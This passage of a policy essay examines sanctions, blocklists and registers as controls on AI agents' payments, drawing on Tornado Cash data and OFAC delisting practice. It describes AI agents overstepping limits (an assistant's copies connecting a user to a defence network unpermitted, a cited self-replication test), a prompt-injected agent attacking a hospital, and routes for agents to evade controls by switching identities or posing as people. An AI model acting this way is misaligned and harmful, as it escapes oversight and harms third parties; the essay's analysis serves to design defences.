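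The share of money seized would be the wrong measure of how well these controls block AI agents. An agent that needs a server succeeds once it has paid for it, even if investigators trace and seize the payment a month later.

### How did listing Tornado Cash affect its use?

The sanctions on Tornado Cash are the best available evidence of what happens when a government lists software that nobody can switch off. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses Ethereum transactions from January 2020 to December 2023 to compare Tornado Cash activity before and after OFAC announced the sanctions on 8 August 2022.

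The announcement seems to have taken users by surprise. The price of Tornado Cash's voting token reached a local peak the day before, and the token's total market value then fell by about 60 percent within days. Use of the service fell sharply too:

| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After the sanctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | Down 74 percent |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | Down 69 percent |
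| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | Down 76 percent |

Combined deposits and withdrawals fell by about 72 percent and stayed low through the end of the data. The study has no comparison group, because OFAC listed all the pools at once, so some of the fall could have another cause, such as the general slump in cryptocurrency that year. But a slump is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop in the weeks after the announcement.

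Brownworth and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. Tornado Cash's main websites went offline, so users lost the easiest way to reach the pools, and some large exchanges began to block transactions with the listed addresses. The sanctions worked largely through companies that had customers and a legal address, while the software itself kept running.

The amount of money held in the pools recovered better than the number of transactions did. Users withdrew a lot of ether just after the announcement, but deposits then built up again. In every pool except the largest, the average amount held was higher after the sanctions than before, and a fuller pool gives its users more privacy.

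The recovery was weaker than it appears. The average for the earlier period includes 2020, when the service was still new, although Brownworth and colleagues also report that deposits came near or above their earlier peaks. On average, the three smaller pools together gained about 2,360 ether, while the largest, which takes deposits of 100 ether, lost about 4,310, so the four pools held less in total than before. People who want to hide large sums need the largest pool, so the sanctions may have hindered them more than small users. The study can't confirm this because it doesn't identify the users or show how many were criminals.

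### Who kept processing the transactions?

Several parties handle an Ethereum transaction before it becomes final. Companies called builders choose transactions and assemble them into blocks. A randomly chosen participant, called a proposer, then selects one of these blocks. The proposer can't see what is in a block but knows who built it. Finally, about 7,500 computers called nodes add the block to their copies of the ledger.

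Brownworth and colleagues measured whether each group avoided handling Tornado Cash transactions. They call this cooperation because many of the people and companies involved may be outside the United States and have no legal duty to comply. Cooperation weakened with distance from the user. Users reacted most strongly, builders reacted later and only partly, proposers hardly changed, and no nodes tried to reject blocks containing these transactions.

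After the sanctions, the share of blocks carrying Tornado Cash transactions rose from about 0.7 percent in September 2022 to about 1.4 percent in December 2023, based on the study's fitted trend. Part of this increase probably came from users returning, so it doesn't show that block builders became more willing to include these transactions.

Many builders became less willing to include Tornado Cash transactions after a trial judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including them. Two others, Titan Builder and Faith Builder, produced over half of the blocks that still did. Brownworth and colleagues find a clear drop in the share of such blocks after the ruling when they leave those two out, but only a small and statistically weak drop when they include them, because the remaining builders picked up many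 of the transactions that others refused.

A handful of willing builders is enough because a refusal only makes the user wait. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If willing builders produce a share *s* of the blocks, at random, a transaction waits an average of 12/*s* seconds to get into one:

| Share of blocks from willing builders | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 12 seconds |
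| 50 percent | 24 seconds |
| 11 percent | Just under 2 minutes |
| 1 percent | 20 minutes |
| 0.1 percent | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Earlier research that Brownworth and colleagues cite measured the actual delay and found that the sanctions slowed settlement by only seconds. That research came out before the August ruling, so the delay may later have been closer to the two minutes in the table. Even a two-minute delay would hardly hinder a money launderer. Builders can stop a transaction only if practically all of them refuse it, whereas a single correspondent bank can stop a dollar payment.

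Brownworth and colleagues nevertheless think that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, because it depended on so few builders. If Titan had begun censoring transactions, users would have had to rely on a few much smaller builders. Titan is a business that a regulator or court could pressure. But anyone can become a builder, so another might have taken its place.

*How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog by two of the same researchers, looks again at the proposers. The two largest, which together handle about 40 percent of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. At least one other large proposer consistently avoided such blocks, so doing so was evidently possible. None of the top ten changed its approach during the study.

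Money doesn't seem to explain this, since fees were 15 to 23 percent lower for blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. The researchers conclude that the large proposers value resistance to censorship for its own sake. That is plausible, but they infer it mostly from the absence of a financial motive. A proposer might also have believed that the sanctions didn't apply to its work, or simply never changed its settings.

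The data end 15 months before the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025, so they can't show whether the users who left came back once it was legal. Knowing that would help to separate users who left because they feared the law from those who left because the websites were gone.

### Which leaks would matter more for AI agents?

The Garantex leak would be much worse with AI agents. Garantex's staff had to set up another exchange and move their customers to it, and OFAC took about five months to list the replacement. An AI agent that has only a wallet and a set of instructions can take a new identity in seconds, with no customers to move. If OFAC took five months to list each new identity, the list would be useless against such an agent.

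The BNP leak would also be wider for AI agents. Ordinary bank payments don't include an agent's identifier even when everybody is honest, so leaving it out takes no effort. BNP's staff had to keep names out of messages that are supposed to contain them, and they left emails that prosecutors later used.

New payment services for agents could repeat Binance's mistake, because they are competing for users and an agent can easily pass a sign-up check that asks only for an email address. Binance's 1.67 million small, automatic trades also look a lot like the payments that agents are likely to make. Regulators would do better to insist on proper checks while these services are small, since Binance had accumulated five years of violations by the time it pleaded guilty.

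A failure like Danske's would probably be about as serious for agents as it is for people, because a bank that ignores warnings about its human customers will also ignore warnings about their software. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI, Arnold warns more generally that autonomous sanctions evasion could overwhelm detection systems that rely on manual work and fixed rules.

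Operators with a lot to lose are a smaller worry. BNP, Danske and Binance all paid billions, partly because they wanted to stay in business. The Texas logistics company has a bank account, property and managers who could go to prison, so it has good reason to control its agent before anyone lists it. The builders that dropped Tornado Cash after the court ruling behaved similarly. An anonymous operator with $500 in a wallet can lose only that $500, so a maximum penalty of $377,700 per payment is no extra deterrent.

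Penalties also come too late to stop an agent that is already causing harm. BNP's violations ended in 2012, and a court sentenced it in 2015. Danske closed its last suspect accounts in early 2016 and pleaded guilty almost seven years later. The attack on Hugging Face was over in days. Fear of a penalty can make an operator more careful beforehand, but it has no effect on an agent the operator no longer controls.

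The Tornado Cash study suggests what might happen if a government put a downloadable AI model on a sanctions list. Large websites would probably remove it, and companies with lawyers would stop using it, so total use could fall sharply. The remaining users would be people who already had a copy or didn't care about the law. Losing a convenient website would also affect an agent less than a person, because an agent can send instructions directly to a smart contract. A 72 percent fall in the use of a dangerous model could therefore leave most of the danger in place.

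## Who would be blocked by mistake, and how would they get off the list?

Banks have good reason to block too many payments. They can be fined for letting through a payment for a listed party, even if they were careful, but refusing an innocent customer usually loses them only that customer's fees. The customer can complain or go elsewhere but will rarely win damages, because the emergency powers act generally protects firms that block property in good faith.

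### How often do banks block the wrong party?

There seems to be no public count of wrongly blocked payments, but OFAC's estimates of its own paperwork give a rough idea of the scale. According to its *Renewal of OMB Authorization No. 1505-0164*, firms send OFAC about 58,000 reports of blocked financial property a year, and it receives about 9,700 applications to release blocked funds, or one for every six reports. Many of these applicants are probably not victims of a mistake, since some want an exception for money that the sanctions do cover. But some people whose money a bank blocked by mistake may never apply, and the figures leave out customers whom a bank turned away.

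A vague entry on the list can cause trouble for decades. OFAC listed a Cuban named Daniel Garcia and identified him only as the manager of a talent agency. It removed him in January 2017, after 23 years. The journalist Pasquali reports that Garcia's entry is considered a case study in how OFAC can inadvertently cut off people who share a listed name.

### Dropping whole groups of customers

A bank can also avoid mistakes about individual customers by refusing the whole group they belong to, which bankers call de-risking. Charities that work in war zones and firms that send migrants' wages home have complained about this for years. Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank did this to its Russian and Belarusian customers, and American banks now do it to outside AI agents.

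The cost of checking alerts may be enough to make a bank drop a customer. Suppose that each year a bank earns $300 from a small company whose AI agent sets off 60 false alerts. At ten minutes each, the alerts take ten hours to review. OFAC's paperwork lists the median wage of a compliance officer as $37.70 an hour, so the reviews cost $377 and the bank loses money on the account. The bank would save money by closing the accounts of all such companies, even if it thought they were all honest.

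A company that loses its account this way can't petition OFAC, because it was never on a list.

### The way off the US list

Under eCFR's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (1997), a listed party can ask OFAC to remove it by arguing that OFAC never had a sufficient basis for the listing or that the circumstances have changed. It can also propose remedies, such as a company reorganisation. OFAC may ask for more information and must answer in writing, but the regulations set no deadline.

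OFAC opened an online portal for petitions in June 2026. According to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*, OFAC aims to check within 7 to 10 business days that a petition is complete, and typically sends its first questionnaire within 90 days of opening the case. After that, the wait can be very long:

| Case | Time from petition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alain Goetz, gold trader, first petition | 15 months | Denied |
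| Goetz, second petition | About 9 months | Denied |
| Pejcic, listed over the Balkan wars | Nearly 3 years | Denied |
| Former captain of an Iranian oil tanker | Nearly 4 years | Undecided when he sued |
| One lawyer's successful petitions | About 2.5 years on average | Removed |

The Goetz dates come from *Goetz v. Gacki*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The captain's wait is his own claim, reported in McLoone's *Iranian Captain Sues OFAC Over Delay In Blacklist Removal* (2026). The average comes from Ferrari, in *Is Removal From the OFAC SDN List Possible?*, and covers only cases he won. These are only a few cases, and people who go to court have probably waited longer than most. But another sanctions lawyer, in *How long does it take to be removed from the SDN list?*, also gives one to three years as the usual range.

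Most petitions that dispute OFAC's evidence seem to fail. Gordon (2025), in *US Treasury Department Blacklisting and the Barriers to Delisting*, estimates that OFAC has denied about 90 percent of them and has granted none since 2017. She bases this on her professional experience of challenging designations, because no public data exist. Petitioners often don't know what they have to disprove. They can ask for a "courtesy document", but OFAC describes this as only a list of the unclassified sources behind the decision. The fuller memorandum may arrive almost entirely blacked out.

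Gordon says challenging a listing can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a listed person can't pay a lawyer from a frozen account unless OFAC grants a licence.

### What can a court do?

Courts defer heavily to OFAC. According to Gordon, judges mostly ask whether OFAC reasoned sensibly from the evidence it had, and seldom whether the accusation is true. That evidence can include classified material, newspaper articles and blog posts. If a listed party wins, OFAC can list it again for a different reason.

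Companies have sometimes won in court when the government's evidence was very general. The Defense Department labelled the electronics maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company because its technology could have military uses. A court rejected that argument because the same technology was common in consumer products. By similar reasoning, an AI agent's ability to write attack software should not be enough to show that it has attacked anyone.

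The Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, got further with constitutional arguments. OFAC froze its assets in February 2004. In 2005 the charity asked OFAC to reconsider, and it sued after receiving no reply, according to Willamette Law Online's *Al Haramain Islamic v. U.S. Dept of Treasury* (2011). In September 2011 a federal appeals court held that OFAC may use classified information but must try to limit the harm this does to the listed party's defence. It also held that OFAC had not given the charity adequate notice of the accusations, according to Georgetown Law's *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep’t of Treasury* (2011). The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges that OFAC also lost on whether it should have obtained a warrant before blocking the charity's assets.

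The charity spent more than seven years proving that OFAC had used the wrong procedure, but it stayed on the list because the court found enough evidence for two of OFAC's three reasons for listing it.

If OFAC blocked an American company's AI agent, the company could make the same arguments about notice and warrants, though the ruling binds only the federal courts in the western states. Most foreign operators could not, because they lack the substantial ties to the United States needed to claim constitutional rights there.

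### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU each require a separate application, so an operator that got its AI agent off the American list might still have its payments blocked there. In Britain, a listed party can ask the government to revoke the listing and then go to the High Court. In the EU, it can apply to the Council, which represents the member states, or to the EU's General Court, according to National Law Review. Many EU listings also expire unless the Council renews them, usually every six or twelve months, whereas an American listing normally lasts until OFAC removes it.

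### Clearing out old entries

OFAC sometimes removes names without a petition. In May 2026 it took 76 outdated entries off the SDN list, including 39 dead people, 14 ships that no longer operated and 13 defunct companies, according to Reuters' *US removing 76 names from sanctions blacklist*. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries* explains that some of the others were people the department had listed more than ten years earlier and could not identify well enough for banks to screen. Businesses had complained about the cost of reviewing false matches.

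OFAC removed another 84 entries in July, including 33 Iraq-related entries from 1991 or 1992. It also added missing details to 22 entries, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury trims 84 people, firms from its sanctions list*. The two rounds covered less than 1 percent of the more than 17,000 entries on OFAC's lists. OFAC had added over 3,000 entries in 2024.

A list of AI agents would become outdated much faster, because operators often replace agents and their identifiers. Old wallet addresses would do little harm, since nobody else is likely to get the same one. Old names and bank account numbers are more dangerous, because an innocent business may later use them. OFAC could give those entries an expiry date and renew only the ones that investigators still needed.

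### Innocent users of a listed agent

If OFAC lists a foreign company that runs a popular AI agent, many of the people who suffer will be its customers. Suppose 100,000 American businesses have each paid $200 in advance. The company has an interest in that money, so any of it still in the United States is frozen, and each customer who wants a refund needs a licence from OFAC. If they all applied, OFAC would receive more than ten times as many applications as it usually gets in a year.

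OFAC could avoid this with a general licence, like the one it issued for Anco Water Supply. The licence could allow refunds and give customers a few weeks to move their work to another agent. But the listed company's agents could keep operating during those weeks, so if they were dangerous, OFAC would have to limit the licence to refunds.

An operator whose agent was hijacked would have a different problem, because the agent did what OFAC accuses it of. The operator would have to show that an intruder gave the orders, or that the operator has since repaired the agent. The operator can change the software in an hour, but OFAC then has to decide whether the new version is safe, and its sanctions officers have little experience testing software. They may not accept the operator's promises either. Goetz offered to report his income and submit to annual audits, and OFAC refused partly because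 it didn't trust him.

The operator could at least petition in its own name to have the agent taken off the list. The regulations let the majority owner of listed property, such as a ship, ask for its removal, and an AI agent would presumably count as its operator's property.

### A purchasing agent with a stolen key

Suppose the Ohio furniture importer's purchasing agent signs each payment with a cryptographic key. A foreign hacking group steals a copy of the key and uses it in an attack. OFAC designates the group and lists the key in the group's entry, without knowing it was stolen from the importer.

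On Monday morning the agent orders $12,000 worth of hinges from a supplier in Taiwan. The bank's software finds an exact match with the listed key. An employee sees that the importer's name and address don't match the group's, but she can't explain why the keys are identical. She decides that the match is probably real, so the bank moves the $12,000 into a blocked account and the supplier doesn't ship the hinges.

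The importer sends the bank the agent's logs on Wednesday. They show that the agent was idle during the attack and that someone had copied the key a week earlier. The bank now believes the importer, but it can't return the money without OFAC's permission.

Once the bank has reported the block, it can ask OFAC to release the money on grounds of mistaken identity. Under the regulations, only the firm that blocked and reported the property can make this request, so the importer depends on its bank. The importer could apply for a licence itself, since anyone with an interest in a transaction may do so. It could also call OFAC's hotline, which Global Sanctions recommends to people a bank has mistaken for someone else. However, OFAC no longer confirms whether a match is false.

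OFAC has no deadline for answering the bank or the importer. If it agrees the block was a mistake, it tells the bank to release the money. The importer gets its $12,000 back with interest, about $40 a month at 4 percent. The interest won't cover the loss if the importer runs out of hinges and has to cancel orders.

The agent's next payment would also match the list, because its key is still listed. OFAC shouldn't remove the key, since the hackers still have their copy. The importer has to give the agent a new key, which takes a minute. But changing keys just after a block looks exactly like evading sanctions, so the importer should tell its bank before making the change.

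### Quicker ways to undo a mistake

A law could let a bank hold an AI agent's payment for three days, then require the bank to release it unless OFAC had confirmed the match. The hold would start as quickly as a block does, but the importer's hinges would have shipped on Thursday.

OFAC might not finish its check before a hold expires. A three-day hold that began when the Hugging Face attack ended would have expired four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. A ten-day hold would have been long enough, but it would have kept the importer waiting a week longer. OFAC would also need more staff. At 58,000 blocks a year, it would have to check about 230 each working day. If each check took an hour, that would occupy about 30 people full-time, not counting any additional blocks caused by AI agents.

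OFAC could build on its existing power to give banks criteria for spotting blocked property and require them to notify OFAC before they process a matching transaction. Congress would probably have to add the automatic release, because a bank that knows a payment involves a listed party currently has to block it indefinitely.

A bank could also suspend the agent's authority to pay and leave the operator's account open. The importer would lose its purchasing agent for a few days, but an employee could still order the hinges and pay the staff. Suspension is as fast as a block if the agent has its own card or account number, but slower if the agent uses the operator's login, because the bank first has to work out which payments come from software. Suspension works well when an honest operator's agent has been hijacked. A dishonest operator could give the money to another agent, so OFAC would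 still have to block the account of a foreign gang that used agents to steal.

If OFAC gave its reasons for a block, the operator would know what to disprove. The importer could have solved its problem much sooner if OFAC had published the date of the attack along with the key. OFAC gives no warning before a designation because the target might move its money, but it could publish the block immediately and a short explanation within a few days. Officials would need time to remove classified details and would sometimes have to leave out a software flaw that other attackers could use.

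Compensating people who are blocked by mistake would require a new law. A party that wins a challenge to its listing under the Administrative Procedure Act can get off the list but can't get damages from OFAC, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026). Congress could offer a fixed payment for each day that the government wrongly held someone's money. This would give OFAC a reason to release the importer's $12,000 quickly, but it might make officials hesitate to stop a dangerous agent when the evidence is uncertain. The government should make the payments, because banks that had to pay for mistakes might refuse all customers who use AI agents.

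## Would a register of permitted agents work better than a list of banned ones?

A blocklist lets everyone transact except the parties on it, so a banned AI agent that can get a new key or wallet for free can pay again within seconds. With a register of permitted agents, banks and sellers refuse any agent without a valid entry, so an agent that drops its identity loses access to payments.

This helps only if a new entry is hard to get. Suppose a dishonest operator's agent can pay for *D* days before somebody blocks it, and a replacement needs *R* days to get an identity. If the operator replaces its agents one at a time, it can keep paying for *D*/(*D* + *R*) of the time:

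| System | Days before a block (*D*) | Days to get a new identity (*R*) | Share of time the operator can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 7 | Almost 0 | Nearly 100 percent |
| Register with instant sign-up | 7 | Almost 0 | Nearly 100 percent |
| Register with a 5-day check | 7 | 5 | 58 percent |
| Register with a 30-day check | 7 | 30 | 19 percent |
| Register with a 30-day check and faster blocking | 1 | 30 | 3 percent |

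The operator could avoid the delay by registering 20 agents in advance and using them one after another. At seven days each, they would last 140 days. To prevent this, the registrar would have to know that one operator is behind all 20 entries and suspend them together, which requires reliable information about who operates each agent.

### What would an agent register as?

Denton suggested registering the wallets that agents control. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) instead proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

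A story set in 2030 illustrates the case for A-corps. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems, and in the process they connect him to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. With an A-corp, investigators could follow the cryptographic signatures back to the A-corp and its owner without having to decide how many agents there had been.

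The owner would give a master key to one managing agent, which could issue limited permissions to others. One agent might be able to read network settings, while another could spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's own act, even if the agent had misused its permission. Victims could sue for the A-corp's assets, and in some cases, such as fraud, courts could also make the owner pay personally.

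Arbel and colleagues expect this to make the agents themselves more careful. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so one that managed an A-corp would try to avoid fines and wouldn't share its keys with agents it distrusted. They also think a copied model without an A-corp would be "unbanked" and would struggle to buy computing power. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't buy any, and these incentives are weak for an agent that can steal what it needs. Linking a key to a responsible person would still be useful if the theory about agents' incentives were wrong.

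*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which registers the agent itself and ties it to a person or company that answers for it. The entry links to machine-readable contracts that set out what the agent may do. Before the agent acts, separate software checks the proposed act against those contracts. The software can allow the act, refuse it, pass it to another part of the system or send it to a person for a decision. If the agent copies itself, each copy needs its own entry beneath the original's and can't have more authority than the original.

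This version would change less for a bank. The Ohio furniture importer would remain the bank's customer and would have registered its purchasing agent. If the agent ran an A-corp, the importer would own a second company, which would presumably need its own account and know-your-customer checks.

### Who would refuse an unregistered agent?

Blycha and colleagues point out that a business could already choose to deal only with registered agents, just as it can refuse customers who won't identify themselves. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough businesses would. Checks cost money and drive some customers away, and a business that never asks can later claim it didn't know. Money launderers and sellers of illegal goods prefer anonymity. Refusing unregistered agents also wouldn't help people who never chose to deal with one, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car.

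The proposal would therefore legally require agents that take economically significant actions to be registered, and businesses to verify the registration. A business that didn't could share liability for any harm the agent caused, and anyone who presented false credentials could face criminal penalties. A milder version would cover only risky fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

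Blycha and colleagues argue that protection grows with the share of agents on the register. They discuss the danger of an agent that copies itself, citing a test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, although the testers had made breaking in trivially easy. They acknowledge that a register wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a machine. But if the agent then tried to buy data or sell its work, every business that checked registrations would turn it away.

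This effect has not yet been measured, though a simulation is under way. The protection may also grow very unevenly as more sellers refuse unregistered agents. Suppose an unregistered agent needs one server and can ask 100 sellers picked at random. If 95 percent of sellers refuse unregistered agents, it will almost certainly find one that accepts. If 99 percent refuse, it still has a 63 percent chance. The chance drops below 10 percent only when about 99.9 percent refuse. A few willing block builders were likewise enough to keep Tornado Cash transactions moving.

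Payment firms are better placed than sellers to check whether an agent is registered. A seller that accepts unregistered agents still needs a firm to process its payments, and there are far fewer card networks and stablecoin issuers than sellers.

### Fixed rules inside the payment

In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note published in April, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) explain where such a check could go. They divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the first, the agent works out what its owner wants and chooses a purchase. The owner might tell it to buy the newest book on a subject at the best price. Because AI models choose among probable answers, the same instruction can produce different purchases on different days.

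The second layer decides whether the payment may go ahead, and the third settles it. Davidovic and Tourpe want both to follow fixed rules that give the same result every time. In the second layer, software would check the payment against spending limits, sanctions lists and a mandate signed by the owner. It could also check whether the agent is registered. An attacker could use hidden commands to trick the agent into proposing a bad payment, but those commands couldn't make a fixed rule accept an invalid entry.

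Davidovic and Tourpe also suggest that regulators consider adding "Know Your Agent" requirements to know-your-customer checks. Software that makes payments would need a verifiable identity linked to a legal entity. Existing checks are designed for transactions that a person approves, but a bank dealing with an agent has to verify both the agent and the authority its owner gave it. They write in their own names, not the IMF's, and say that they aren't prescribing policy.

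Visa and Mastercard are already building their own registers, which give agents cryptographic signatures so that merchants can tell them apart from malicious bots. Private registers may arrive well before a public one. If a card network removed an operator, that operator might have less right to an explanation or an appeal than a law could give it.

### Can a bank tell an agent from its owner?

A bank can refuse unregistered agents only if it can recognise them. The bank can identify the importer's agent if it signs a payment with its registered key, but if the agent logs in with the importer's password, the payment appears to come from the importer. Arbel and colleagues would put no new identification duties on people who transact for themselves. That is sensible, but it gives an unregistered agent a good reason to pose as a person.

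Banks could make it harder for unregistered agents to make payments by giving registered agents separate access and requiring a fingerprint or similar proof that a person is present for all other payments. An owner could still approve payments that an unregistered agent had prepared, but at least a person would have to approve each one. A criminal could also pay somebody to approve payments all day. Requiring approval would slow down an agent that pays every ten seconds, but it wouldn't do much to stop one large transfer.

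Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as an agent. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, defines financial agents by whether they can start or shape a transaction under delegated authority, regardless of their intelligence. A simple script with a wallet could qualify, while a chatbot that can't create obligations would not. Officials wouldn't have to measure intelligence under this definition, but it might also cover a company's payroll software unless the law made an exception.

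Cryptocurrency is the biggest gap. Gong notes that a conventional bank has to check identity and open an account before software can trade, whereas a cryptocurrency wallet already lets software pay without either step. A stablecoin issuer could allow transfers only between registered wallets, but then every person who used the coin would have to register too, because otherwise an agent could claim that its wallet belonged to a person.

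### Who checks that the entries are true?

Arbel and colleagues compare their register to the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. The register would hold each A-corp's public key, and a seller could check an agent's signature against it in milliseconds. A valid signature would prove that the agent had the matching private key, but not that the named owner was real or in charge.

Blycha and colleagues think the state offices that already register companies could also register AI agents. They would accept either a government register or an accredited private one, as long as it was independent of the companies that build and deploy agents. They would also build on national digital identity schemes, which already have rules for accrediting those who verify people's identities. Their design uses open protocols from the company Nooriam. A government could replace the register's software,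 but for now it would depend on Nooriam for the protocols' specification, testing and certification.

Existing checks on companies and bank customers have a mixed record. The A7 Network's sub-agents presumably passed customer checks at hundreds of banks, Danske's Estonian branch often didn't know who owned its customers, and American companies no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN. The operator of a dangerous agent could likewise pay a stranger to pose as the agent's owner.

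These are known failures, and nobody knows how many launderers the same checks turned away. They also show that forming a company and opening an account take real effort, unlike creating a new wallet. Even a flawed register would make it harder to get a new identity.

Arbel and colleagues list identity-switching by criminals as an objection to their plan, but they don't address it in their replies to objections. In a footnote, they say that registration fees and capital requirements would create friction, and that splitting a business among many A-corps would disrupt its work. This answers the objection well for a company with regular customers, but not for a thief.

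A deposit could make switching agents more expensive. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by Kevin Werbach with three levels of registration, the highest of which requires a bond. If the bond were $10,000 per agent, an operator with 20 spare agents would tie up $200,000 and could lose more of it each time officials caught an agent.

### Borders, privacy and small operators

An agent may deal with sellers in several countries in one day. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's agent registrations, as they do with companies, if the registrations meet minimum standards. Dishonest operators would then look for the country that checked least, much as shipowners can register their ships where the rules are looser. Countries would also have to recognise each other's suspensions. If Singapore suspended an agent and the United States went on accepting it, the operator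 would lose only its Singaporean business.

The European Union already requires providers of some high-risk AI systems to register them in a database. According to Blycha and colleagues, the entries don't control what a system does once it is running, and the database probably leaves out most AI agents.

A register also creates a new store of personal information. Arbel and colleagues would hide the owner's name from sellers unless investigators needed it, as happens when a customer pays by card. Blycha and colleagues would keep names and the contents of contracts out of the register's record. But if an agent showed every seller the same number, sellers could combine their records and learn that its owner had bought both medicine and a divorce lawyer's time. If every seller checked every payment with the register, whoever ran it would learn this too.

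Short-lived credentials would solve the second problem. The register could renew an agent's credential at regular intervals unless it had suspended the agent's entry, so sellers wouldn't need to check with the register for each purchase. A suspension would take full effect only when the agent's current credential expired. An agent that pays every ten seconds could make up to 8,640 more payments on a credential that lasts a day, but only 60 on one that lasts ten minutes.

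Requiring a bond would burden small operators more than large ones. A bank could easily afford a $10,000 bond for an agent that handles millions of dollars, but a student whose agent spends $20 a month could not. The law could exempt agents that spend little, but a criminal could then spend $20,000 a month through 1,000 exempt agents. The limit would have to apply to the total that all of one person's agents spend, and the person's bank could enforce it when it issued cards for the agents.

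### Suspending agents and sanctioning operators

The two systems fail in different places:

| | Blocklist | Register |
|---|---|---|
| An agent nobody has heard of | Can pay | Can't pay |
| A blocked agent with a new key | Can pay until someone lists the key | Can't pay until it gets a new entry |
| Who does the paperwork | The government, for each target | Every operator |
| Effect of a technical failure | Some banned agents get through | Many harmless agents may stop |
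| Easiest way round it | Take a new identity | Pose as a person or use a false owner |

A government could combine the two approaches in a new law. The register would give banks a stable identifier for each agent, which they now lack. Once an agent's entry was suspended, every bank would reject that agent's payments, but its operator could still use its own account. A suspension would do less damage than a sanctions designation and be easy to reverse, so the law could allow it on weaker evidence for the first few days.

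This system would cover the Texas logistics company's agent even though the emergency powers act doesn't. Registration would be required to use an agent for payments, as it is to drive a car, and wouldn't depend on a foreign threat.

Sanctions would be for foreign operators who refused to register and kept sending agents into the financial system under false names. OFAC would need a legal ground for listing them. It could use the cyber programme if their agents had broken into computers, but the president or Congress would have to create a new ground for listing them for refusing to register. The new law could set fines or prison terms for American operators who refused.

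A central power to suspend agents is dangerous if misused. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed kill switch can become a single point of failure, and that an attacker who triggered it could shut down legitimate services. They prefer several points of control and gradual responses. The register could first lower an agent's spending limit or require a person to approve its payments, and suspending a large group of agents could require two officials' consent.

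### One suspension, from flag to refused payment

Suppose the Texas company registers its freight-booking agent with a limit of $2,000 a day and credentials that last ten minutes. An intruder hides commands in an email that the agent reads. The agent rents a server and uses it to try stolen passwords on a hospital's network.

At 2:00 a.m. the hospital notices the attempts and alerts the cloud company that owns the server. The agent hasn't signed the attack with its registered key, and no attacker would. But the cloud company had to check the agent's registration before renting it the server, so its records show which registered agent was using it. If the agent had stolen the server, investigators might not have been able to trace the attack any further.

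The cloud company sends its evidence to the register at 2:40. An official reviews it, suspends the entry at 3:10 and tells the Texas company why. The register sends the suspension to banks and card networks. As in the system Blycha and colleagues describe, it also cancels every permission the agent has passed to other agents, so the agent can't get round the suspension by asking a copy to pay.

At 3:12 the agent tries to rent a second server for $600. The company's bank checks the credential, finds that the entry is suspended and rejects the payment. Even if the notice hadn't reached the bank, the agent's last credential would have expired by 3:20.

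A haulage firm might have accepted a booking from the agent at 3:11, before hearing about the suspension. Blycha and colleagues explain that the Texas company could still be bound by that booking, because the common law protects someone who relies in good faith on an agent's apparent authority. A new law would have to specify whether an entry in the register counts as notice to everyone.

In the morning, an employee books the day's freight by hand. The company finds the email, fixes the flaw and sends its logs to the register. An official restores the entry with a limit of $200 a day for the first week.

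The suspension works because the company is honest. A dishonest operator could log in at 3:13 with its own password and pay for the server as a human customer. To prevent this, the bank would have to recognise that the same customer was trying to make the payment it had just refused, and the register would have to suspend the operator's other agents before one of them tried to make the payment.
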